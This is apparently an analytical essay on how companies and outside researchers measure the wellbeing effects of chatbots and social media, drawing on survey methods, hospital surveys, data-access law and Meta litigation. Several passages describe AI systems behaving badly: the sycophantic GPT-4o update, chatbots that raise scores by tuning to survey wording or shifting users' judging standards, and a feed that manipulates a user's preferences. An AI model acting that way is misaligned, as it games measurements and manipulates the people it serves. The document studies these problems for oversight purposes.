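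The reference period, the time a question covers, also has to fit the change under study. If a company releases a new version ten days before a survey about the past four weeks, only 10 of the 28 days fall after the release, so an accurate average over the period would show about 36% of the effect. Anthropic asked people in one of its capabilities questions whether they could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier. Someone whose progress stopped in March could still truthfully agree in September because of what they learned the previous autumn and winter. Answers to a question like this are slow to show a change between two surveys six months apart.

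Asking only about today avoids most recall errors, but the answer depends partly on how that particular day went. Short diaries, in which people answer one or two questions every evening for a week, reduce this noise. Suppose people's normal moods differ from one another with a variance of 1, each person's daily mood varies around their normal level with a variance of 1, and one day's variation does not carry over into the next. The variance of a single day's answer is then 1 + 1 = 2, while the variance of a seven-day average is 1 + 1/7 = 1.14. A week of diaries from 1,000 people would be as precise as a single-day survey of 1,750. In practice moods do carry over, so the advantage is smaller. Diaries also take more effort, so more people drop out, especially those who are having a hard week.

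### How earlier surveys change later answers

Answering a survey once can change how people answer it the next time. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018), Shrout, Stadler and colleagues randomly varied when people began answering repeated surveys. First-time respondents tended to report more negative feelings and symptoms than people who answered on the same date but had done so before. A company that surveys its users twice, with no comparison group, could mistake this pattern for an improvement in their mental health.

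Questions can also draw attention to things people had not noticed. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's participants agreed less in September than in March that they controlled how much they used AI and that their use was a considered choice, although the overall intentionality score did not change significantly. They may have lost some control. But a person asked in March whether she opens Claude out of habit may start to notice how often she does, and answer more critically in September without having changed her behavior. Other participants learn how a questionnaire works and answer the second one faster and with less thought.

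A company can check whether an earlier survey affects later answers by waiting until the second date to survey a random third of its sample. Suppose the people who answered both times average 4.12 on the second date, while those answering for the first time average 4.18. The difference of 0.06 points comes from the earlier survey or from attrition since then. If the company compares two versions of a product and surveys both groups on the same schedule, the effect of repeated questions will mostly cancel out, unless one version makes people more sensitive to the questions, for instance by encouraging them to reflect on their moods.

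### What keeps people answering

Paying participants and shortening the questionnaire are the best-supported ways to raise response rates. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues pooled hundreds of randomized trials in *Methods to Increase Response to Postal and Electronic Questionnaires* (2009). In postal surveys, money multiplied the odds of a reply by about 1.9 and a shorter form by about 1.6. Paying in advance worked better than paying on completion. Anthropic already paid its participants. If a shorter form had the same effect on its follow-up, the response rate would rise from 28.5% to about 40%, so most of the original participants would still be missing.

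The length of the wait also affects how many people respond. In the UK trial of personal advice, 95% of participants came back, but after only two to three weeks. That trial and Anthropic's study differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how many respondents Anthropic lost because of the wait alone.

Standing survey panels, whose members have agreed to answer questions regularly, make it easier to follow people for months, and organizers can reach members even after they stop using the product. But few members may use any particular chatbot, and regular respondents are the most exposed to the effects of repeated surveying.

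Contacting people outside the product probably reduces bias more than its effect on the response rate suggests, because it can reach people who have quit. A few extra answers from them can correct an average more than many extra answers from daily users. Researchers can reach them by collecting an email address and a phone number at the start and asking permission to use them after an account closes.

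Payment can follow the same logic. Offering everyone a slightly larger reward may mostly attract people who resemble those already answering. A company could instead draw a random sample of the people who have ignored every reminder and spend heavily on reaching them. With Anthropic's figures, it might pick 200 of the 1,568 missing participants, telephone them and offer each $100. If 160 answered, the cost in payments would be $16,000. Their average would stand in for most of the missing group, and the gap between the worst-case bounds would shrink from 2.86 points to about 0.57, before allowing for sampling error:

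0.715 × 0.20 × 4 = 0.57

A gap of 0.57 points is still about six times the fall of 0.09 that Anthropic measured. The company would have to reach nearly all of the 200 original participants to confirm a change that small across the whole group without making assumptions about those who didn't respond.

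## Surveys run by outside bodies

A company that surveys its own users decides whom to ask, what to ask, when to ask it, how to analyze the answers and whether to publish them. It can use each of these decisions to make its product look better without falsifying any answers. An outside survey leaves these decisions to another body, such as a university, a polling organization or a government agency like the UK AI Security Institute.

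| Decision | What the company can no longer do | What it can still do if it supplies the users or the data |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Pick contented users, or train on the people who will answer | Leave people off the list |
| What to ask | Choose wording that suits the product | Accustom users to the survey's wording |
| When to ask | Send the survey after a pleasant session | Prepare users, if it learns the date |
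| How to analyze | Report only the favorable comparisons | Define or withhold the usage data |
| Whether to publish | Bury a bad result | Delay or cut results through a right of review |

A biased list of users can distort a survey as much as a biased question. Suppose a company gives a university the addresses of everyone who was active in the past month. If the 10% of users who were inactive have an average wellbeing 0.5 SD below the rest, the survey's average will be 0.05 SD too high, however carefully the university samples from the list. The company could cause this bias unintentionally, since many firms count only active users. The university could compare the length of the list with the number of accounts, or recruit users from the general population instead.

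### How the US hospital survey works

Hospitals in the United States have worked under such a system since 2006. The HCAHPS survey (pronounced "H-caps") asks patients about their hospital stay, so it measures experience of care, which is narrower than wellbeing. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, sets the rules. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), the scores published in April 2026 rest on about 2.32 million completed surveys from 4,349 hospitals. The procedure is as follows:

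1. The hospital sends a survey firm a list of the patients it has discharged.
2. The firm removes people whom the rules exclude, such as psychiatric patients and those discharged to nursing homes, and draws a random sample. Every eligible patient must have a chance of selection.
3. It first contacts each sampled patient between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, by mail, phone or email, and stops collecting answers 49 days after that first contact.
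4. It sends the answers to CMS, which adjusts and publishes them.

Eighteen firms with CMS approval collect 99.98% of the surveys. Each hospital needs at least 300 completed surveys a year, and firms aim for 335 to be safe. To reach that target, a firm has to sample about 1,550 discharges a year if 17% of patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest respond (the current national average). It must keep surveying everyone in the sample even after reaching 300, so nobody can stop when the scores look good.

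CMS adjusts the results for differences between hospitals' patients, including age, education, health, language and type of care. If maternity patients everywhere rated their hospital 0.3 points higher than surgical patients did, and they made up half of one hospital's respondents but a tenth of another's, the first hospital would score 0.12 points higher for the same care without the adjustment. CMS also corrects for how late each patient answered and whether the survey came by mail, phone or email.

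A chatbot survey could adjust for similar traits, preferably as they were before people started using the product. If a chatbot damaged its users' health, adjusting for their current health would hide part of the harm.

### Coaching the respondents

Hospitals have a reason to influence the answers, because CMS publishes the scores and uses them in setting payments. CMS bans any communication intended to influence the answers, and any incentive for taking part. Under CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024), staff may not wear buttons with "Always" or "10" on them, which are the best possible answers to many of the questions, or tell patients that the hospital hopes for a 10. They may ask "Are the nurses answering your questions?" but not "Did the nurses always answer your questions?", which is too close to the survey's language. A poster that promises courtesy and respect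 also breaks the rules. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026), which covers patients discharged since July 2026, lists no change to the rules on communicating with patients.

A list this specific suggests that hospitals have tried such things, but doesn't show how often. Undated training slides from LSUHSC, a medical school in Louisiana, give "Use scripting to improve ratings" as an aim and teach doctors and nurses to reinforce one another's scripts. The slides also mention better care, which is hard to separate from improving ratings. A nurse who explains a medicine more clearly has improved the patient's stay, but repeating the word "always" may improve only the score.

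*Physician communication coaching effects on patient experience* reports that coaching hospital doctors with simulated patients did not significantly improve their HCAHPS communication scores, although some answers on a similar survey did improve. Most earlier programs that trained doctors in communication had no effect on HCAHPS scores either. These results could mean that the survey is hard to manipulate, or that it is slow to register real improvements.

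The bans still leave hospitals with an incentive to choose practices for their effect on the score. Until fiscal year 2018, answers about pain management counted towards hospitals' payments, and some clinicians feared that this put pressure on them to prescribe opioids. CMS took the pain questions out of the payment formula, replaced them in 2018 with questions about how staff talked about pain, and dropped those in 2019. Although an outside body wrote the questions and a separate firm asked them, hospitals could still have raised their scores by giving treatments that pleased patients at the time and harmed them later.

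Hospitals keep other kinds of influence. They choose and hire the survey firm, the cover letter preferably carries their letterhead, and they compile the list of patients. CMS strongly encourages them to submit the entire list. If they leave people out, they must report how many and why, which makes it harder to drop dissatisfied patients unnoticed. To suppress a bad result, most hospitals would also have to leave the federal quality-reporting program and lose money.

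### Asking people what they used

HCAHPS can match each answer to a hospital because the hospital's records show who stayed there. Outside bodies that survey chatbot users usually have no such records, so they have to ask people which chatbots they used.

Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organization, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. It found that 39% think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. For stress, the figures were closer, at 29% and 22%. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of them said chatbots do more harm than good for loneliness. No AI company could influence the sample or the wording. But the survey collected opinions about chatbot users in general, some from people who have never used one, so it can't show whether any user's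 wellbeing has changed.

The Neely indices, which the University of Southern California runs with a standing survey panel, measure personal experience more directly. Panel members report which services they have used in the past 28 days and whether they had particular experiences there, such as something that affected them badly or a meaningful connection with another person. Because the answers are about specific services, researchers can compare companies and look for trends across repeated rounds.

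Self-reported use is a source of error in any such survey. Few people know which model answered them last week, and many misjudge how long they spent. Suppose people's estimates of their hours correlate at 0.4 with their true hours, and true hours correlate at −0.10 with wellbeing. If the errors are unrelated to wellbeing, the survey will show a correlation of only 0.4 × −0.10 = −0.04. But the errors may well be related to wellbeing. Someone who feels bad about using a chatbot may overestimate the time spent on it, and the survey could then exaggerate the link.

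### Tools that the researcher controls

Researchers can record use themselves, and even change part of the product, if people agree to install a browser extension. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, did this with 1,810 Facebook users in the United States. They recruited participants through Facebook ads, offered them a $21 gift card for completing the study, and described it only as academic research on social media. After six weeks of recording people's normal use, the extension assigned them at random to one of four groups:

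- 413 people saw almost no ads, because the extension hid them.
- 414 people, the control group for the first, saw an unchanged feed.
- 538 people saw ads that Facebook had chosen for other users.
- 445 people had each ad replaced with itself, which reproduced any side effects of the replacement software.

Hiding ads cut the number people saw by 82% relative to other content, but raised their active time on Facebook by only 6% over the next six weeks. People who saw other users' ads clicked on fewer of them, and their active time fell by 13% over nineteen weeks. Neither change affected how much money people wanted to leave Facebook for four weeks.

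The last result is an outside check on Facebook's own no-ads holdout. Both studies found no significant difference in how much people valued the service. Universities and research foundations, not Meta, paid for the extension study. It did not measure wellbeing, but researchers could add wellbeing questions to the same design.

More than 75% of participants in every group remained after six weeks of changed ads, and more than half remained after nineteen, with no difference in dropout between the groups. Facebook changed its website's code during the study, which caused errors on 4.9% of the days recorded, and faults in the extension itself affected up to another 1%. Facebook's system also supplied slightly less targeted ads to the people whose ads the researchers had replaced, which shows that a product that keeps learning from its users can adapt to an experiment even when its maker doesn't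 know about it.

The approach has narrower uses for chatbots. An extension could delete praise from the start of each reply or hide suggestions to continue the conversation, but it could not show how the chatbot would have behaved if its developer had never trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The original extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, so a similar one would miss everything people typed into a phone app.

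### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Companies hold far better records of use than researchers can collect, and sometimes share them. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) believes to be the first of its kind, three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude: a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

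The outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample, and software sorted the answers into clusters. The researchers received a description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company paid for these analyses and that its staff read every cluster description before passing it on. The researchers later submitted their drafts to Anthropic, which asked for some corrections to their accounts of the method.

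The reason for this review is privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a cluster that describes an unusual problem in an identifiable small group could expose its members. Punishing the researcher responsible would not undo the leak. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data before publication. In two weeks they failed to identify any user, though they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software.

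The argument against this arrangement is that the company under study decides what the researchers see. Anthropic limited its review to privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy, and the agreements let the researchers publish inconvenient findings. Within those limits, Anthropic had the final say over what to share. It removed or edited clusters that covered 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. It told the researchers why in each case, and says that among descriptions of misuse it cut only those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. The Oxford figure excludes all the results for one question, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading.

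The researchers could not check these reasons because they never saw the originals. The percentages are small, but if a problem is as rare as the severe belief distortion that Sharma and colleagues looked for, every case could fall within the edited 4%. The Imperial College team examined the clusters Anthropic was about to publish. An auditor who also read the removed clusters could confirm, without making them public, that Anthropic had cut them for the stated reasons.

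A more basic limitation of the pilot for measuring wellbeing is that it relied on Claude to judge how users felt. The Oxford group's early results suggest that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but Claude also judged the warmth, and Anthropic warns that nobody had validated the method for judgments about emotions. A model that mistakes politeness for happiness in conversation will make the same mistake in the research. Claude's errors do not always favor Anthropic, since it tends to overstate problems when describing clusters and may label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Each study also drew a separate sample, so researchers could not follow the same people over time or ask them how they were doing.

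A company could fix the last problem by forwarding an outside survey to a random sample of users and letting the outside body match the answers to a few usage details, such as the model version and weekly hours. The outside body would not need the conversations, but it would still depend on the company to draw the sample fairly and report the hours correctly.

### Legal access in the European Union

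Companies can end voluntary programs whenever they like. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order the company to hand over data needed to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and make their results public free of charge. The regulator decides whether to change a request that the company says would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

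The Act's definitions do not clearly cover chatbots. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, which does not describe a private conversation with a model. A chatbot that searches the web is closer to the definition of a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. Even if it designated a chatbot as a search engine, researchers and companies could still dispute whether Article 40 covered conversations in which the chatbot did not search the web.

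The article also gives researchers access only to data. They could ask for usage records or the results of a company's past experiments, but they could not make the company randomly assign its users to two versions of a chatbot.

### What independence costs

If an outside body cannot assign users at random, it cannot separate the effects of two chatbots from differences between the people who chose them. It can look for events that resemble an experiment, such as an outage or a feature that reaches one country before another. It can also ask the company to assign users at random and to label the groups only A and B until the analysis is finished. Random assignment would make the comparison valid, but the survey would again depend on the company.

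Outside samples are often too small to answer the most important questions. If 3% of adults use a chatbot heavily for emotional support, a survey the size of Pew's would include about 105 of them, and the standard error of their average wellbeing would be about 0.1 SD. A company could use its own logs to find and invite thousands of such people. The extension study compared only 827 people to measure the effect of hiding ads. With one wellbeing survey at the end, it would have had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.2 SD, four times a typical large effect from a change to a feed's ranking.

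The results also arrive late. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues finished recruiting in December 2024 and published in February 2026. Anthropic's partners began work in February 2026, and two of the three were still writing up their findings that August, when the company described the pilot. The HCAHPS scores for release in August 2026 cover patients who left hospital between October 2024 and September 2025.

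Hospitals change slowly enough for year-old HCAHPS scores to remain useful, but AI developers may replace a model before its scores are published. If HCAHPS had covered chatbots, answers about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would first have appeared around April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew it. They would also have been part of a twelve-month average, and the update lasted less than a week, or about 1% of the days. Late results can still help judge a practice that developers carry over from one model to the next, such as training on thumbs ratings, but only if developers disclose which models they trained that way.

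## Separating the people who measure from the people who tune

An AI developer that cannot wait a year for outside results can try to build similar independence within the company. The main obstacle is that staff who read the survey answers can tune the product by hand.

Suppose a survey of held-out users has ten equally weighted questions on a five-point scale. A new version of a chatbot raises the average answer to "I feel understood" by 0.30 points and leaves the other nine unchanged, so the overall score rises by 0.03. A product manager who sees only the overall score learns that this version did slightly better, but one who sees all ten results learns which question to work on and can instruct the chatbot to restate the user's feelings at the start of every reply. The score will probably rise again in the next survey, even though no model was trained on the answers.

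How much staff can learn depends on the detail they receive. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, so six quarterly results carry at most six bits, enough to distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences of results. If each of the ten questions is reported in one of five bands, a single report can carry up to 10 × log₂ 5 ≈ 23 bits, and six reports about 139. Some of that detail is chance, but from the rest the team can learn which behavior changes the answers to which wordings.

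A firewall limits this leak. A full one gives the people who measure a separate reporting line and budget, a right to publish, and a stated power to delay a launch. They keep their questions and samples hidden from the product team, write their analysis plans in advance, and release results on a schedule.

### Banks, clinical trials and official statistics

Banks have long needed people who check a measurement without profiting from it. They use models to estimate how much a portfolio could lose, and a trader can take bigger positions when the estimate is low. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have each model validated by people who neither built nor used it. Validators examine the data and assumptions, compare forecasts with what happened, and can recommend limits on a model's use. The regulators called this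 "effective challenge" and said it depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a measurement group that answers to a risk officer or a board committee, with a budget that the head of product cannot cut and pay that does not depend on launches.

A separate reporting line can still fail under pressure. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office, which was exceeding its risk limits, adopted a new model that cut its estimated risk by about half. The bank's separate model review group approved the model. The bank's own task force later found that reviewers had felt pressure to approve it quickly, and that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile. The office later lost about $6 billion.

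Clinical trials have a way to hide results from people with a stake in them. A data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the drug's sponsor, watches the trial while it runs. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team compares the treatment groups for the board. The board first meets the sponsor in an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment, then reviews the comparison in a closed session. It then tells the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without giving the figures. If the sponsor knew its drug was slightly behind, it might change whom it recruited or which outcome it emphasized.

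Unlike a clinical trial, a wellbeing survey cannot safely publish its outcome measures in advance. Knowing the outcome measure doesn't change the drug, but a product team that knows the survey questions can redesign the product around them. The measurement group could instead publish the topics it covers, draw each survey's questions from a larger pool, and disclose a question's exact wording only after retiring it. To hide who is in the sample, the group would have to send invitations from outside the product and keep the list of recipients out of the usage logs that engineers search.

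The trial practice of writing the analysis plan before seeing the results applies here unchanged. With ten questions, five age groups and two survey dates, analysts can make 100 comparisons. If the product has no effect, about five of these will look significant at the 5% level, and two or three will favor the product. Staff who choose what to report after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find something favorable. A plan with one main comparison and a rule for missing answers removes that choice.

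Official statistics show why timing needs rules too. A 2008 order normally lets UK government departments show their statistics to a short list of ministers and officials up to 24 hours before publication. Recipients can prepare a response but may not try to alter the release. The Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in July 2017. *Drift Begone!*, by Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, found that market prices had tended to move in the direction of the coming figures before publication, and that this stopped once early access ended. Information had apparently leaked even though only a short list of people saw the figures, at most a day early. At a company, a fixed release date also stops executives from delaying a bad result until after a launch, or asking for more analyses until it improves.

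In the same system, a department's senior statistician decides what a release contains and when it appears, rather than the minister. Researchers inside a company would need the same right in writing. A workable clause might give the company 30 days to object on grounds of privacy or trade secrets, after which the researchers could publish.

The power to delay matters most when the product's own score looks good. In the late 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives, and the trial randomized patients only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats. In 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Such boards can normally only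 make recommendations, but a sponsor that ignored a warning of harm would have to answer to regulators and ethics committees.

A product launch has no such backstop, so the company has to write down who can stop it and on what evidence. Suppose the rule is to delay any version whose measured effect on wellbeing is below −0.03 SD, and the survey has a standard error of 0.02 SD. The rule would delay a version that truly lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD about 84% of the time. Product teams will remember the false alarms, which would delay about 7% of versions that have no effect.

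### Project Mercury and the trials of 2026

A wellbeing experiment that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran in 2020 is now the subject of a court dispute over who controls such research. The account comes from a filing by lawyers suing Meta for US school districts, which Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. In a project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating accounts. According to internal documents quoted by the plaintiffs, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Horwitz wrote that the study covered Facebook and Instagram, but a later version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025),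 mentions only Facebook.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. They also allege that researchers privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid, and that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relied on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions". When Horwitz's report appeared, the underlying documents were not public and Meta opposed their release.

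Meta's objection to the method could have some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it makes people unhappy may expect to feel better and say that they do. But Meta could have foreseen this before the study began. If it had written an analysis plan and committed to publishing, it could have printed the objection beside the results and let readers judge both. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta raised the objection after seeing the results and then stopped the work.

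A published experiment from the same year points in the same direction. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD. The control group also deactivated for the first week, so these figures show the effect of five further weeks away, whereas Mercury measured the first week. The index also leaves out loneliness and social comparison, so the results don't confirm Mercury's.

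The two studies differed more clearly in who could stop them. The published experiment was part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics, who registered their plans in advance, took no pay from the company and had the final say over the papers. Meta employees co-wrote the papers and handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, judged the research trustworthy but titled his assessment *Independence by permission* (2023), because Meta had decided what the academics could study. In this case the academics kept the right to publish despite unfavorable results, although the paper appeared in a journal six years after the experiment.

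No federal jury has yet ruled in the school districts' litigation. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school district case in May 2026, and the next is due in January 2027. Juries have reached verdicts in other cases:

- On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) gives the penalty as $375 million. The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about effects on children's mental health.
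- A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

Neither verdict is a finding about Project Mercury. The Los Angeles plaintiffs cited a different internal study, Project Myst. According to the campaigners' newsletter *JUDGEMENT DAY*, that study supported the claim that parents cannot stop addiction once it starts.

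A third trial, which state attorneys general brought in Oakland, produced testimony but no verdict. Prothom Alo's *Meta, US states agree $16.7b settlement in landmark teen safety case* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted under oath that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few people had adopted them in early tests. A right to publish addresses this problem, in which a company has a measurement but tells the public only about the product. Meta settled in the trial's second week without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge signed the agreement on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

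The settlement creates part of a firewall through an outside auditor, which Meta and the states choose jointly and Meta pays for. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor has access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If it identifies a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, although JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) mentions public summaries. Prothom Alo gives the auditor's term as ten years, but IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* gives five.

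The auditor's task is to check whether Meta keeps its promises on matters such as time limits and age checks, which it could do without asking teenagers how they feel. Meta has separately agreed to establish an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. The foundation is more likely to measure wellbeing, but its independence will depend on who appoints its directors and whether it can run experiments.

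These lawsuits also give companies a reason not to measure wellbeing. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, obtained through the courts. An executive could conclude that it is safest not to study wellbeing at all. A standing commitment to measure and publish makes that less tempting, because people would notice if the company skipped a scheduled survey.

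### What AI developers have disclosed

In October 2025, OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on what healthy interaction with AI should look like. Most of the members are researchers in psychology, mental health or children's development. Their posts outside OpenAI support a claim of independence, but their role is advisory, and OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. The announcement provides for regular meetings but does not give the council its own survey, access to users' answers, the right to publish or the power to delay a launch.

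In September 2024, OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releases. Together, these could in principle let a wellbeing concern delay a launch. But the tests grade the model's replies and don't include users' reports of how they are doing. OpenAI also has not said publicly that a fall in users' wellbeing would trigger a delay.

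Measuring and tuning appear to have overlapped at OpenAI. WIRED reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's model policy team, which helps decide how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, had led the company's October report on how well ChatGPT handled such conversations. The team had good reason to do both, since it understood the failures best, but under the banking guidance a different group would have checked its results.

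Anthropic's societal impacts team studies how people use Claude and how it affects them. In March 2026 the company moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, alongside its economic researchers and the group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The team now has a documented reporting line outside product development, though it still reports ultimately to the company's leadership. Anthropic has not made public the team's budget, whether it can publish over an executive's objection, or how much say it has over launches.

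Anthropic's six-month survey, in which users' sense of their own capabilities fell, shows that the company will publish an unwelcome result, but not that the researchers could have published it over the company's objection. To document such a right, Anthropic would have to release the rule that grants it, preferably with a record of each time somebody invoked it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior problems. It would need to release the same kind of evidence, because the promise doesn't identify anyone outside the product organization who could enforce it.

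### The cost of keeping researchers apart

Product staff have a serious objection to this separation. Researchers who never attend product meetings will not know that a memory feature is launching in March, so they will ask about loneliness when they should have asked about privacy. Their results will arrive after the team has moved on. A product manager who hears only that wellbeing fell by 0.03 SD will not know what to fix and will be tempted to dismiss the drop as noise. The bank regulators listed influence among their three conditions because validators cannot act as a check if everyone ignores them.

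The company also pays twice for some work, because a separate group needs its own survey specialists and engineers, who would otherwise be improving the product. Each hidden question needs testing before use.

Much of the objection falls away if information can move freely in one direction. Before each survey, the product team can tell the measurement group everything: what it plans to launch, which users it worries about and what it thinks might go wrong. The measurement group can even sit in on product meetings. Only the flow back needs limits. An arrangement might run like this:

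1. The product team submits its plans and concerns each quarter.
2. The measurement group chooses questions from its pool and draws a sample, and discloses neither.
3. On a fixed date it reports whether overall wellbeing rose, fell or showed no clear change, and does the same for three or four broad areas such as relationships or sense of competence.
4. If an area has fallen, it releases the questions behind the result, with the answers, so that the product team can find the cause.
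5. It retires those questions and replaces them with others on the same subject.

The fourth step gives the team the diagnosis it needs, and the fifth stops it from tuning to the questions used to evaluate the next version. Replacing questions makes trends harder to read, because a new question may draw higher or lower answers than the old one for reasons unrelated to the product. The group can estimate that difference by asking a separate sample both questions in random order before it retires the old one.

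Even coarse results leak a little information with every report, so the group needs to limit how many versions it will judge, much like the limits on how often held-out data can be used. Coarse results also don't persuade a manager who distrusts the whole measurement process. Persuading that manager requires a record of correct warnings, which takes years to build. The group can build one only if the company launches some versions despite a warning and then publishes what happened to their users.

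## Why an independent survey cannot insulate a changed respondent

A firewall can hide a survey from the product team, but the people who answer it have still spent months using the product, which may have changed how they judge their lives. A product can affect a survey answer along three paths:

- product → moment, wording or channel of the question → answer
- product → the person's life → answer
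- product → the person's reporting standard → answer

If an outside survey arrives by email a month after use, the product cannot influence how the question is asked. The product can still affect the answer by changing the person's life, which is the effect the survey is meant to measure. But it can also change the person's reporting standard, meaning how good a life must be to earn a given rating. No choice of sender, date or sample can separate these two effects, because the person gives a single answer that reflects both.

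### Two effects in one difference

When an outside body surveys people who have used a product for six months and comparable people who have not,

difference in reports = effect on wellbeing + effect on reporting standard

The effect on wellbeing is the difference the survey would show if both groups still scored their lives by the same standard. The effect on the reporting standard is how much higher or lower users score the same life because of the product. It is positive if they have become easier to please.

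Survey answers combine changes in users' lives with changes in the standards they use to judge those lives, so a score alone can't show which has changed. Suppose a tutoring chatbot helps its users learn and makes them more ambitious, so they become harder to satisfy. Suppose also that a companion chatbot gradually replaces its users' friends and persuades the users that everyone is lonely anyway, so they rate their lives more highly.

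| | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on wellbeing | +0.15 SD | −0.05 SD |
| Effect on reporting standard | −0.05 SD | +0.15 SD |
| Difference in reports | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD |

A company that saw only the survey would think the two products equally good.

Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of standards at the start, but over six months the companion may change its users' standards as well as their wellbeing. The experiment correctly estimates the total effect on answers but cannot separate these two changes. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the total more precise. With a million respondents, half in each group, the company would know the companion's effect on reports to within about 0.004 SD but would still not know whether it had improved anyone's wellbeing.

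Comparing two versions of one chatbot is somewhat safer because any shift in standards that both cause will cancel out, but so will any harm that both cause.

### Preferences that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most methods of training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the system might do. In their model, this rule depends on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

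In their central example, a feed can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Treat each step as a day. Bob at first scores a day with conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the feed stops, he goes back to his original views. Over ten days, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

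| What the feed does | Original Bob scores every day | Believing Bob scores every day | Bob scores each day as it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories daily | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

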